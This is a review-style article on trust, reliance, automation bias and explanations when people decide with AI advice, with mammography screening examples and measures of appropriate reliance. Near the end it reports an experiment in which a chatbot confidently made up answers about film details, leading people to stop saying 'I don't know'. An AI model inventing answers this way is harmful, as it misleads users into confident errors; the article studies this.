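# Trust, explanations and security when people decide with AI advice

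## The basic terms: trust, reliance, explanation and security

In AI-assisted decision-making, a computer system recommends a decision and a person makes the final one. The person improves the result only by following the advice when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. Psychologists and engineers first asked whether pilots and plant operators could do this, and computer scientists and doctors now ask the same about people who use AI.

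In Swedish breast screening, for example, two radiologists normally read every mammogram, an X-ray image of the breast. In the MASAI trial, as Lund University describes it, software scored each examination for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists would read it. The software also marked suspicious findings on the image. According to AJMC (2026), radiologists saw a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked regions with scores from 1 to 98. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to ordinary double reading. HealthDay's *AI-supported mammography screening noninferior to double reading for interval cancer rate* (2026) reports as the main result that 1.55 women per 1,000 in the AI group had a cancer that came to light between screening rounds, compared with 1.76 in the other group. This result compares the two arrangements as a whole and doesn't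 show how individual radiologists responded to particular marks.

Suppose the software marks a faint shadow that the radiologist had passed over. She can recall the patient for more tests or leave the matter there. If the mark is wrong and she accepts it, that is overreliance. If the mark is right and she rejects it, that is underreliance. Appropriate reliance means avoiding both, and avoiding them because she can tell good marks from bad ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure these things, put weight on that last condition. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will usually decide well, but is only complying with it. (How to turn the idea into a number is a matter of some dispute.)

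### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Trust, trustworthiness and reliance are different things, though people mix them up in everyday speech. Most researchers start from the definition of trust in *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by two engineers, Lee and See. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the individual has something to lose. Researchers usually measure trust by questionnaire. Trustworthiness is a property of the system, namely how capable it is at the task. Reliance is behaviour, such as whether a radiologist follows the system's mark.

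Trustworthiness, trust and reliance can each occur without the others. A radiologist may dismiss the marks made by excellent software because an older product at the same hospital raised too many false alarms. The software is trustworthy, but she neither trusts it nor relies on it. She may also trust it fully but not use it, because the queue is so long that she never opens the marks. Lee and See mention this obstacle in industrial settings, where operators trust the automation and intend to use it but lack the time to engage it. She may also trust software that is no longer trustworthy. If the hospital replaces its X-ray machine and the software copes badly with the new images, she may keep trusting it until somebody notices the missed tumours.

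People may also have to rely on a system they do not trust, as Raees and Papangelis point out. This can happen under the Swedish design, which sends a mammogram with a low risk score to a single reader. A radiologist who thinks the score is worthless still depends on it, because no colleague will look at the image after her.

Trust and reliance can also differ when nobody is forced to use AI. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students as they compared human and AI answers to electrical engineering questions. The students considered teaching assistants the better source but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. They used AI a great deal, even though they considered it error-prone. One called it "terrible at math" but also the only option at two in the morning. Eight interviews cannot show how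 common this is, and the students' reliance was self-reported. Still, it is plausible that trust depends on how competent people judge a source to be, while use depends on convenience and privacy.

Lee and See explain the gap between trust and reliance with a sequence borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust is the attitude in this sequence, so other factors can still affect what people do. Self-confidence is one of the better-documented factors. Operators tended to choose manual control when they were confident in themselves and doubted the automation, and automatic control when they had little confidence in themselves. A rise in trust scores is therefore weak evidence that people's decisions have changed, let alone improved.

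Trust calibration is the match between how reliable a person thinks the system is and how reliable it is. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. But a match on average is not enough. Suppose software makes equal numbers of marks in fatty and dense breast tissue, and is right 95% of the time in fatty tissue and 65% of the time in dense tissue. A radiologist who assumes 80% accuracy for every image is right on average, but she trusts the software too little on fatty tissue and too much on dense tissue. Lee and See would say that her trust lacks resolution, because large differences in capability produce little or no difference in trust. They also call for specificity, which means that trust attaches to particular functions of the system and adjusts when its performance changes, for instance after a software update.

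### From control rooms to decision aids

These distinctions came out of research on automation, though the worry behind them predates the terms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) discusses industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. It describes how designers who think of the human operator as unreliable automate whatever they can. The operator keeps the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the system and taking over when it fails.

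Bainbridge argued that people are badly placed both to monitor an automated process and to take over from it. Manual skill fades without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent months monitoring may be clumsy when taking over, which is when something unusual has gone wrong. Operators also lose their knowledge of the plant and their feel for its current state. Those who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Laboratory studies of vigilance had shown that even motivated people cannot watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. An alarm can do the monitoring instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

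Bainbridge describes a harder problem in the same paper. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. If the computer takes more into account than a person can, and does so faster, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training. Her argument draws on earlier studies of operators, and the paper contains no experiment of its own. A radiologist's position differs somewhat from the operator's, since the radiologist decides every case instead of waiting for a breakdown, but the harder problem still applies, at least where the software reads images better than the radiologist does.

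In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two errors people make with automation, and other researchers adopted the terms. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to poor monitoring and biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly cause disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley traced them to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the detected condition is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, and that software marks 90% of the women with cancer and 10% of those without. It will mark about 5 women with cancer and about 99 without. A radiologist who ignores the marks will be right about 19 out of 20 marked cases, and ignoring them easily becomes a habit, even though the few correct marks are the reason for having the software.

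Parasuraman and Riley also used the term abuse, by which they meant designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation. Bainbridge made a similar complaint, but Parasuraman and Riley added that such decisions can themselves produce misuse and disuse, so a user's carelessness can often be traced back to the design.

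Lee and See asked what role trust plays when people rely on automation too much or too little. In one of their examples, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. In another, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Lee and See argued that trust guides people when a system is too complicated to understand fully. People base that trust on how the system has performed, how it works, and what its designers intended it to do. A small fault with unpredictable results damages trust more than a large, constant one, and people will keep using faulty automation if they know about the fault beforehand.

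They advised designers to "design for appropriate trust not greater trust". Their recommendations included showing users the system's past performance and its intermediate results. They also suggested that a simpler, less capable system might sometimes be the better choice because people can judge when to rely on it.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence. It shows up in two kinds of error, which Skitka defined in *Automation*, a report for NASA. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong prompt without checking it against other information, or despite that information. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not flag it. A radiologist makes a commission error if she recalls a healthy patient because of a stray software mark, although the image shows nothing wrong. She makes an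 omission error if she overlooks a visible tumour because the software did not mark it.

Skitka tested both with 80 undergraduates on a simplified flight simulator. The students kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching a map and a set of gauges, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half of them had an automated aid that announced the events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events, and students who had it missed 2.44 of those six on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these wrong instructions 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed any.

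Despite this bias, the students with the aid did better overall, with about 89 correct responses in 100 against 84 for those without it. They also underrated the aid, estimating that it was right about 81% of the time when the true figure was 94%. Overtrust, in the sense of overestimating the aid's accuracy, therefore cannot explain why they followed it when it was wrong. They may have been saving effort during a demanding joystick task, though the experiment did not test this separately. According to earlier work cited in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), people are more likely to trust a system unduly when its output is harder to verify, which fits this explanation.

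Doctors in training show a similar bias, which can affect one step of a decision but not another. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* describes a simulation in which radiology residents saw wrong AI estimates of cancer risk, placed each finding in a standard category and then chose how to manage the patient. In 19.4% of the cases they categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the AI's estimate.

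However, people who change their answer after seeing AI advice are not always deferring to it blindly. In another mammography study, *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, residents explained why they had revised a category. Sometimes the AI had drawn their attention to a finding they had overlooked, and about as often they simply trusted it over their own first judgement. Researchers cannot distinguish these reasons if they record only the changed answer.

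### What appears on the screen

In current research, an explanation is any information that accompanies an AI's advice and bears on why the AI gave it. If people follow bad advice because they cannot easily check it, giving them an explanation is an obvious remedy. Bainbridge had earlier pointed out that operators who must check a computer's decisions in detail can do so only if the computer uses methods they can understand and works at a speed they can follow.

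Feature attribution identifies the parts of the input that most influenced the output, for example with a heat map that is brightest over a cluster of white specks on the mammogram. A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have altered the output. For example, this mass would have scored 3 instead of 9 if its edge had been smooth rather than ragged. Explanation by similar cases shows earlier examples alongside the new one, such as three past mammograms with comparable masses, two of which turned out to be cancer.

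The fourth kind is a written rationale from a language model, such as "The mass has an irregular margin and is larger than at the last screening, which suggests malignancy." A model can write a rationale that reads like a colleague's note but has little to do with how it, or another system, arrived at the score. Researchers call an explanation faithful when it reflects how the system reached its output, whether or not it sounds plausible. Heat maps can also be unfaithful, since many methods for drawing them only approximate the model. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, confident language will make automation bias more likely, but notes that none of the studies it covers had tested this directly. Romeo and Conti, who reviewed 35 studies of automation bias, judge that explanations in general may make a system more acceptable to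 its users but often do not make the users' decisions more accurate.

Advice can also be wrong because someone has deliberately tampered with it. An attacker who alters the image, the software or the explanation may leave the screen looking normal, and the radiologist has only the screen to go by. Lee and See cite evidence that sabotage affects people's trust differently from an ordinary hardware or software failure, but that difference can help only someone who knows which has happened.

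## How appropriate reliance is defined and measured

A radiologist who agrees with a correct software mark may have followed it, or she may have spotted the tumour herself and ignored the mark. Her final decision is the same either way. To know whether she relied on the software, and whether she was right to, researchers need some idea of what she would have decided without it.

### The two-step procedure

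Most experimenters measure appropriate reliance by asking for two decisions. The participant studies a case and answers alone, then sees the AI's advice and answers again. Psychologists had long used the same method to study how people take advice from each other. Raees and Papangelis looked for experiments that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour and found 22, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Twenty used a procedure with two or more steps. Twenty also recruited lay people or crowd workers, so the measures have rarely been tested on professionals.

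Asking people to answer before they see the AI's advice can change the behaviour that researchers want to record. People may stick to their first answer (anchoring) and so follow the AI less than they would if the advice had arrived with the case. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, based a widely used pair of measures on this two-step procedure, but acknowledge that it only approximates real behaviour. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that many real decisions involve no independent first judgement. They reanalysed an image-classification experiment that had compared the two-step procedure with showing the advice immediately. Participants who first answered alone followed the AI less often and were less accurate than those who saw the advice immediately.

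### Three views of the same case

The person's first decision, the AI's advice and the person's final decision can each be right or wrong, which makes eight combinations. Raees and Papangelis found three ways of classifying them. Ten of the 22 studies took the traditional view, which is based only on whether the advice was right and whether the final decision followed it. Another ten took the appropriateness view, which comes from Schemmer and colleagues and covers only cases where the person and the AI first disagreed. The other two took the dominance view of Cabitza and colleagues, who asked in *AI Shall Have No Dominion* (2023) whether the AI's influence on the person did good or harm.

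| First decision | AI advice | Final decision | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | wrong | wrong | overreliance | not counted | detrimental reliance |
| wrong | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial underreliance |
| wrong | right | wrong | underreliance | incorrect self-reliance | detrimental self-reliance |
| wrong | right | right | appropriate reliance | correct AI reliance | beneficial overreliance |
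| right | wrong | wrong | overreliance | incorrect AI reliance | detrimental overreliance |
| right | wrong | right | appropriate reliance | correct self-reliance | beneficial self-reliance |
| right | right | wrong | underreliance | not counted | detrimental underreliance |
| right | right | right | appropriate reliance | not counted | beneficial reliance |

Suppose a radiologist misses a tumour, the software doesn't mark it, and she keeps her answer. Under the traditional view she has overrelied, although the advice changed nothing. Under the appropriateness view the case doesn't count. Now suppose she misses the tumour, the software marks it, and she changes her mind. Most people would call this the ideal outcome, and it is also ideal under two of the views. Under the dominance view it is "beneficial over-reliance", because over-reliance there means that the person deferred to the software,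 whether or not the result was good. Anyone comparing overreliance figures from different studies has to check which meaning the researchers used.

Schemmer and colleagues give two reasons for leaving out the four combinations in which the person and the AI first agree. If the person's final answer is also the same, nobody can tell whether she relied on the AI or on herself. If she abandons the shared answer, she is relying on neither. They also see an ethical difference between a person who made a mistake because of the AI's advice and one who would have made it anyway, which the traditional view does not distinguish.

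### RAIR and RSR

In a hypothetical example, two radiologists, Ana and Ben, read the same 100 difficult mammograms and decide whether to recall each woman. Before seeing any AI advice, they give identical answers. In 56 cases both they and the AI are right, in 24 only the AI is right, in 14 only the radiologists are right, and in 6 everyone is wrong. Ana and Ben therefore each score 70% alone, and the AI scores 80%.

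Ana then considers each case where she and the AI disagree. She switches to the AI's answer in 15 of the 24 cases where the AI is right, and keeps her own in 9 of the 14 where it is wrong. Ben always follows the AI. Neither changes an answer that matches the AI's.

Schemmer and colleagues describe such behaviour with two ratios:

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the person switched to the AI's right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

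Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the person kept a right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

Ana's RAIR is 15/24, or 0.625, and her RSR is 9/14, or about 0.64. Ben's RAIR is 1 and his RSR is 0. Yet both get 80 answers right, Ana with 56 + 15 + 9 and Ben with 56 + 24. Someone who could always tell good advice from bad would have a RAIR and an RSR of 1 and would get 94 right, missing only the 6 cases where both the person's first answer and the AI's advice were wrong.

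RAIR and RSR have to be read together. Ben's RAIR is perfect only because he never rejects the advice. A simple check is to compare how often a person switches when the advice is right, which is RAIR, with how often she switches when it is wrong, which is 1 minus RSR. Ben switches in 100% of both cases. Ana switches in 62.5% of the cases where the advice is right and in 36% of those where it is wrong, so she can tell right advice from wrong to some extent.

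This check changes how to read Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment, in which 200 people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Half saw only the AI's verdict, and the other half also saw which words had influenced it. With the verdict alone, RAIR averaged 29.6% and RSR 71.9%, which means that participants switched to right advice 29.6% of the time and to wrong advice 28.1% of the time. They hardly distinguished between the two. They mostly kept their first answers, which anchoring may partly explain. The researchers, however, took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice.

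With highlighted words, RAIR rose to 38.9%, a borderline significant increase, and RSR fell to 69.5%, which may be due to chance. Participants now switched to right advice 38.9% of the time and to wrong advice 30.5% of the time, so the highlighting may have helped them tell right advice from wrong slightly better. By contrast, participants who trusted the AI more had a higher RAIR and a lower RSR, meaning they accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong.

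Scores for individual participants are imprecise. Each participant judged 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong about eight of them. Since people were right only slightly more than half the time, one person's RSR is based on four or five reviews, and a single change of mind can shift it by 20 points or more. It is also hard to compare experts with beginners, because an expert's RAIR covers only the cases she got wrong at first, and those are probably harder than the ones a beginner gets wrong.

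Measuring reliance with two ratios also leaves open how high they must be for reliance to count as appropriate. Schemmer and colleagues consider reliance appropriate if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, a result other researchers call synergy. Together they do better than the AI if the person gets more cases right by rejecting bad advice than she gets wrong by rejecting good advice. Ana does each 9 times, so she ties with the AI and falls just short of the standard. Where the person is more accurate than the AI, the two together must also do better than the person, so good advice has to correct her more often than bad advice misleads her. In the hotel-review experiment, neither group did significantly better than people working alone.

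Raees and Papangelis, by contrast, emphasize the ability to tell good advice from bad. A person can, like Ana, be fairly good at this without achieving synergy.

### Why reliance and decision quality must be kept apart

If a hospital looked only at accuracy, it would conclude that Ana and Ben use the software equally well and would have no reason to treat them differently. But Ben adds nothing to what the software could do alone, and Ana rejects good advice. The difference would also matter if the software's accuracy fell to 60%, because Ben's would fall to 60% too, while Ana might catch some of the extra mistakes.

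Schoeffer and colleagues separate the quantity of reliance, meaning how much of the advice a person follows, from its quality, meaning whether she follows the right parts. In their example, an AI is right in 7 cases out of 10 and a person follows it in 7 out of 10. She gets all ten decisions right if she rejects the three wrong recommendations, but only four if she rejects three correct ones. At the same rate of following, her accuracy can be 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on which recommendations she rejects.

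People can also reach the same accuracy by relying on advice in very different ways. Suppose that people follow half of this AI's advice at random, which gives them 50% accuracy. One explanation makes them follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. Another makes them follow 90%, and all the advice they reject is correct. Accuracy rises to 60% with either explanation. In the second case, people have become worse at choosing what to reject, and they do better only because they now reject so little. When an AI is right more often than not, anything that persuades people to follow it more will tend to raise their accuracy, even if they learn nothing about when it is wrong. An experimenter who reports only accuracy could therefore conclude that an explanation or other aid helped people judge the advice when it only persuaded them to follow more of it.

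Schoeffer and colleagues score the quality of reliance with a number, Q. It is 0 if the person's accuracy is the lowest possible for someone who follows that much advice, and 1 if it is the highest possible. Ana's final answer matches the AI's in 82 cases: the 62 where they agreed from the start, the 15 where she rightly switched and the 5 where she wrongly did. She rejects the other 18 recommendations. If all 18 had been wrong, she would have scored 98%, and if all had been right, 62%. Her 80% is halfway between, so her Q is 0.5. Ben has no Q, because someone who follows every recommendation has no choice about which to reject.

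The AI's accuracy appears in the formula for Q, so it has some influence on Q, although they recommend Q for comparing studies on the grounds that it has none. For people who follow the AI more often than it is right, rejecting advice at random gives a Q of 1 minus the AI's accuracy. Random rejection would give Ana 0.2, so her 0.5 is well above chance. If the AI were right only half the time, 0.5 would be the chance level. Schoeffer and colleagues calculated Q for two published experiments. In an experiment on interactive explanations, the AI was 67% accurate, so chance was about 0.33. The Q values were 0.29 and 0.22, which means participants chose what to reject slightly worse than at random. In an experiment on fairness, the AI was 57% accurate, so chance was about 0.43. Q ranged from 0.50 to 0.53, somewhat better than random.

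### Comparing people with an ideal decision-maker

The measures described so far depend on whether the advice turned out to be right, which can be unfair. If an AI is right 95% of the time on a certain kind of image, and nothing distinguishes the images it gets wrong, a radiologist who follows its wrong advice on one of them has made no error of judgement. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, therefore compare people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. They also consider how much a mistake matters, since choosing wrongly between the AI's answer and one's own makes little difference if both were about equally likely to be right.

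They begin by defining reliance as the probability that a person goes with the AI when it disagrees with her first answer. Ana follows the AI in 20 of 38 disagreements, so her reliance level is 53%. Ben follows it in every disagreement, so his is 100%.

Next they imagine a rational decision-maker. She sees the case, the person's first answer, the AI's advice and any explanation, and she knows how often such signals have accompanied right and wrong answers in the past. She picks whichever of the two answers has the higher expected payoff. Her average score is the rational benchmark, the highest that anyone could expect from combining the two sources. If she could always tell from the signals which answer was right, she would score 94% on the 100 mammograms and follow the AI in 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%. Guo and colleagues call this level of reliance appropriate. By this definition,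 Ana relies on the AI too little and Ben too much.

They then calculate the rational baseline, which is the score the rational decision-maker would get if she could not look at individual cases and had to choose either the AI or the person for all of them. Here she would choose the AI and score 80%. The benchmark is 14 points higher, which is the most that using the person and the AI together could add.

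Ana scores 80%, so she gains none of it. To find out why, Guo and colleagues would imagine a rational decision-maker who must follow the AI exactly as often as Ana does, 20 times in 38, but may choose when. This decision-maker would follow the AI in 20 of the 24 cases where it is right and in none where it is wrong, and would score 90%. So Ana loses 4 of the 14 points because she follows the AI too rarely, which is called reliance loss. She loses the other 10 because she follows it in the wrong cases, which is called discrimination loss. Ben always follows the AI, and a rational decision-maker who had to do the same would also score 80%. All 14 points he loses are therefore reliance loss, and his discrimination loss is zero. This doesn't show that Ben can tell good advice from bad, because he never tries to.

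Diagnosing Ben and Ana separately is useful because they need different remedies. Ben first needs to stop accepting all of the AI's advice. Ana needs help seeing which advice is good, since telling her to trust the AI more in general would gain her at most 4 points.

The labels, however, are inconsistent. Guo and colleagues would say that Ana underrelies, since her reliance level is 53% and the appropriate level is 63%. Schoeffer and colleagues would say that she slightly overrelies, since she ends up agreeing with the AI in 82 cases and it is right in only 80. They differ because of the 6 cases where Ana and the AI were both wrong. Schoeffer and colleagues count those as advice that Ana should have rejected, while Guo and colleagues count only disagreements. The traditional measure is the share of wrong recommendations accepted, which gives Ana an overreliance rate of 55% (11 of 20). But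 a formula in the appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review counts only right answers changed to wrong ones, as a share of all disagreements, which gives 13% (5 of 38). An overreliance rate therefore means very little without its formula.

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school admission test with the help of an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had found that explanations brought no further improvement, and suspected that they made people overrely on the AI. Guo and colleagues agree that participants followed the AI more often than a rational decision-maker would have, but found that this lowered their scores very little. A rational decision-maker who followed the AI just as often would have scored almost as high as one free to follow it less.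 Nearly all of the gap between participants' scores and the best achievable score came from following the AI on the wrong questions. If that is right, warning people to rely less on the AI would have helped little, and an explanation would have to help them recognise the questions the AI was likely to get wrong.

The reliability of this finding depends on the benchmark, which is hard to estimate because each test question is different, so nobody can count how often the AI is right on questions exactly like it. Guo and colleagues' main analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the ideal decision-maker knows, in effect, how each question turned out. The 94% figure for the mammograms rests on the same assumption. This assumption makes the benchmark too high and exaggerates discrimination loss, because it counts information no one could have seen as something people missed. Guo and colleagues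 therefore repeated the analysis with a cautious benchmark, grouping similar cases and letting the ideal decision-maker learn only from the groups. Discrimination loss was still the larger part.

The framework can also show that an experiment was badly suited to its purpose. In an earlier hotel-review study by Lai and Tan, the AI was so much better than the participants that even the ideal decision-maker gained little from consulting the participants. It therefore makes little sense to blame them, or the explanations they saw, for the lack of synergy.

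The framework's ideal decision-maker must choose between the person's answer and the AI's, so the framework does not suit estimates on a continuous scale, where people often settle somewhere in between. Discrimination loss does not distinguish people who misjudge the AI from people who misjudge themselves. Like RAIR and RSR, it also requires a right answer to score against, and Raees and Papangelis point out that the output of generative AI often has none.

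### Whether participants had enough information

In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that before calling people biased, researchers should ask whether a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best decision from the information the experiment provided. She would need to know what she can choose, what might turn out to be true, how the researchers will score her, and enough about how the advice relates to the truth to put a probability on each possibility. They checked 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions. In 39 of these, the researchers drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 of the 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

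Their main example is an imaginary experiment in which people decide whether to book flights that may be late. An AI predicts whether each flight will be late and reports its confidence. Participants know that the AI is right 80% of the time and that every mistake costs them 50 cents, but not how often flights are late, and they get no feedback. Participants who also see explanations follow wrong advice more often than those who don't. The researchers in the example conclude that explanations cause overreliance.

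However, participants may not be able to tell from the confidence figure how likely a delay is. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the AI reports 80% confidence for each of 100 flights. It predicts a delay for 20 of them and is right about 8. It predicts no delay for the other 80 and is right about 72. The AI is right 80 times in 100, which matches its reported confidence, but when it predicts a delay, the chance of one is only 40%. A participant who sees "delay, 80% confidence" and does not book makes the wrong choice, even though they followed the advice sensibly.

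The right choice also depends on how decisions are scored. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, she should book a flight with a 40% chance of delay. Under another possible set of payoffs, from Hullman and colleagues, booking earns 50 cents if the flight is on time and loses a dollar if it is late, while not booking loses 50 cents if the flight is on time and earns 80 cents if it is late. Booking the same flight then loses 10 cents on average and not booking gains 2 cents, so she should not book. If participants aren't told the scoring rule, they have to guess what the researchers want, and two people who guess differently can rationally give different answers.

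In their version of the example, Hullman and colleagues object that the confidence figure accounts for the flight's details but not for the AI's prediction. This makes no difference if the AI always makes the same prediction from the same details, because the details then determine the prediction. The objection holds if the figure is an average over many flights with different predictions, as in the numbers above. It also holds if participants cannot tell what kind of figure they are seeing, which is a second problem that Hullman and colleagues raise.

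When participants have enough information, researchers can ask where they went wrong. Hullman and colleagues list four possible errors. Participants may start with the wrong idea of how common delays are, misread the display, give the new information too much or too little weight, or arrive at the right probability and then choose badly. They may also have misunderstood the task, which can look like any of these errors.

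The criterion affects how to interpret published findings, including those of Schemmer and colleagues. They told participants how much they would earn for a right answer but not how accurate the AI was. The AI was generally right about 86% of reviews, but they had picked the reviews for the study so that it was right about exactly half. On a question with two possible answers, such advice is no more accurate than a coin toss, unless something reveals when it is right. An ideal reasoner who knew this and saw no such clue would have kept her own answer every time, for a RAIR of 0. Yet Schemmer and colleagues describe a RAIR of 29.6% as a "severe share of under-reliance". Their participants could not have known how much reliance was right, so it is hard to call them biased toward relying too much or too little.

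Skitka's flight simulator experiment does much better. Her students knew that they could always trust the gauges, so they had no good reason to side with the automated aid against the gauges, however often they believed the aid failed. The experiment left open only how much the joystick task mattered, and a student who thought it mattered most might reasonably have skipped some checks of the gauges. The experiment suggests that some studies don't need to meet every requirement on Hullman and colleagues' list. Participants don't need to know the AI's error rate when one choice is better whatever they believe about the AI.

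Measuring appropriate reliance also requires deciding how capable the ideal reasoner should be. On a law school admission test, a perfect reasoner would solve the problem from the text and ignore the AI. That standard correctly counts every wrong answer as a failure of reasoning, but it doesn't help researchers measure reliance. For tasks like this, they need a less demanding standard, such as Guo and colleagues' cautious benchmark.

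Experiments that leave out this information may be more realistic, since people outside the laboratory rarely have it either. A doctor may have no idea how often her software is wrong about patients like the one in front of her. That realism is a good reason to run such experiments, but it does not justify describing their results as bias. The experiments can still show the effect of explanations. If researchers randomly assign people to see explanations or not, and those who see them accept more wrong advice, then the explanations caused the increase in that experiment, whatever an ideal reasoner would have done. But this does not show that people were irrational to respond as they did. If a hospital never tells its radiologists that the software is much less accurate on dense breast tissue, a radiologist who trusts it too much there may be reasoning well from what she knows.

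## Whether people follow good AI advice and reject bad advice

Older experiments on machine advice asked whether people favour a human adviser or an algorithm, and two well-known papers reached opposite conclusions. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey studied forecasts of outcomes such as how well business school applicants would do. Some participants first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how far off each one was. Everyone then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next forecasts or on a human's. Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less willing to choose it, even if they had also seen it do better than the human. The researchers called this reluctance algorithm aversion.

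Logg, Minson and Moore reported the reverse in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). Participants estimated quantities such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then saw another estimate as advice and could revise their own. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it came from people. Participants moved further towards the same advice when told it came from an algorithm. Psychologists measure this movement as the weight of advice, which is the distance from the first estimate to the final one, divided by the distance from the first estimate to the advice. Someone who guesses 70 kilograms, sees 80 and settles on 74 has a weight of advice of 0.4.

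In the 2015 experiments, Dietvorst and colleagues let people see the algorithm make mistakes, while Logg and colleagues' participants knew nothing about its record. The 2015 participants also had to tie their whole payment to one forecast or the other, and a person may give some weight to a number without being willing to do that. In several of those experiments, the human alternative was the participant's own forecast. When Logg and colleagues made people choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, the preference for the algorithm shrank, which brings the two papers' findings closer together.

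In *Does algorithm aversion occur in advice taking?*, Schultze and Darrah treat being able to watch the algorithm perform before deciding as essential to algorithm aversion. They also use the term only for a dysfunctional preference that persists even when the algorithm is more accurate.

People also have a milder preference for human advice, even without a bad experience with AI. In one experiment in *Robo-investment aversion* (2020), participants read that human and computer advisers on stocks performed about equally well, and they still chose the human 57.3% of the time. This is not aversion by Schultze and Darrah's definition, because choosing the human did not mean accepting worse advice. The American Marketing Association's *When consumers prefer human advice over AI and what policymakers should know* summarises a meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of many studies. It found that people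 generally preferred human advice when they had to decide whether to follow it, but rated AI advice as equally valid when they only had to judge it.

Comparing advisers this way shows which one people tend to favour. To learn whether people reject bad advice, the experimenter also has to control when the advice is wrong.

### Advice that is almost always wrong

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested AI advice that was wrong nearly every time. In five experiments, 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* or of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Online text hardly mentions such details, so the chatbot, Step 3.5 Flash, tended to make something up. In the first four experiments, participants in the AI groups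 could choose whether to consult the chatbot on each question. In the fifth, its answer appeared automatically.

All participants could also decline to answer, and the main measure was how often they did. Measures such as RAIR and RSR score every answer as right or wrong, so they can't account for "I don't know". Yet outside the laboratory, "I don't know" is often the best response, because it leads a person to look something up, order another test or ask a colleague.

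| Experiment | People | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | no | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | no | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | no | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | | yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | 843 | no | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | | yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
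| 4 | 853 | no | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | | yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The largest fall, from 44% to 3%, comes from experiment 1b alone. Marcoccia and colleagues ran that experiment with recorded wrong answers because the live chatbot in experiment 1a had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. In experiment 2, even people without AI rarely declined to answer. The researchers suspected that asking for a confidence rating after every question had encouraged guessing, so they dropped the ratings in later experiments.

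Without payment for accuracy, people with the chatbot got 9.2% of the questions right, compared with 27.5% for people without it. They attempted more questions but got fewer right in total, so the chatbot must have displaced right answers that some of them would otherwise have given. People with AI were also more confident. In experiment 2, average confidence on a scale from 0 to 100 was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it when no money was at stake, and 37.7 and 73.5 when money was at stake.

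In experiments 2 to 4, participants earned ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payment would make people decline more often, but that the increase would be smaller for those with the chatbot. Payment raised the rate of "I don't know" by only a few points, and by about as much with AI as without it, so none of the three experiments confirmed the predicted difference.

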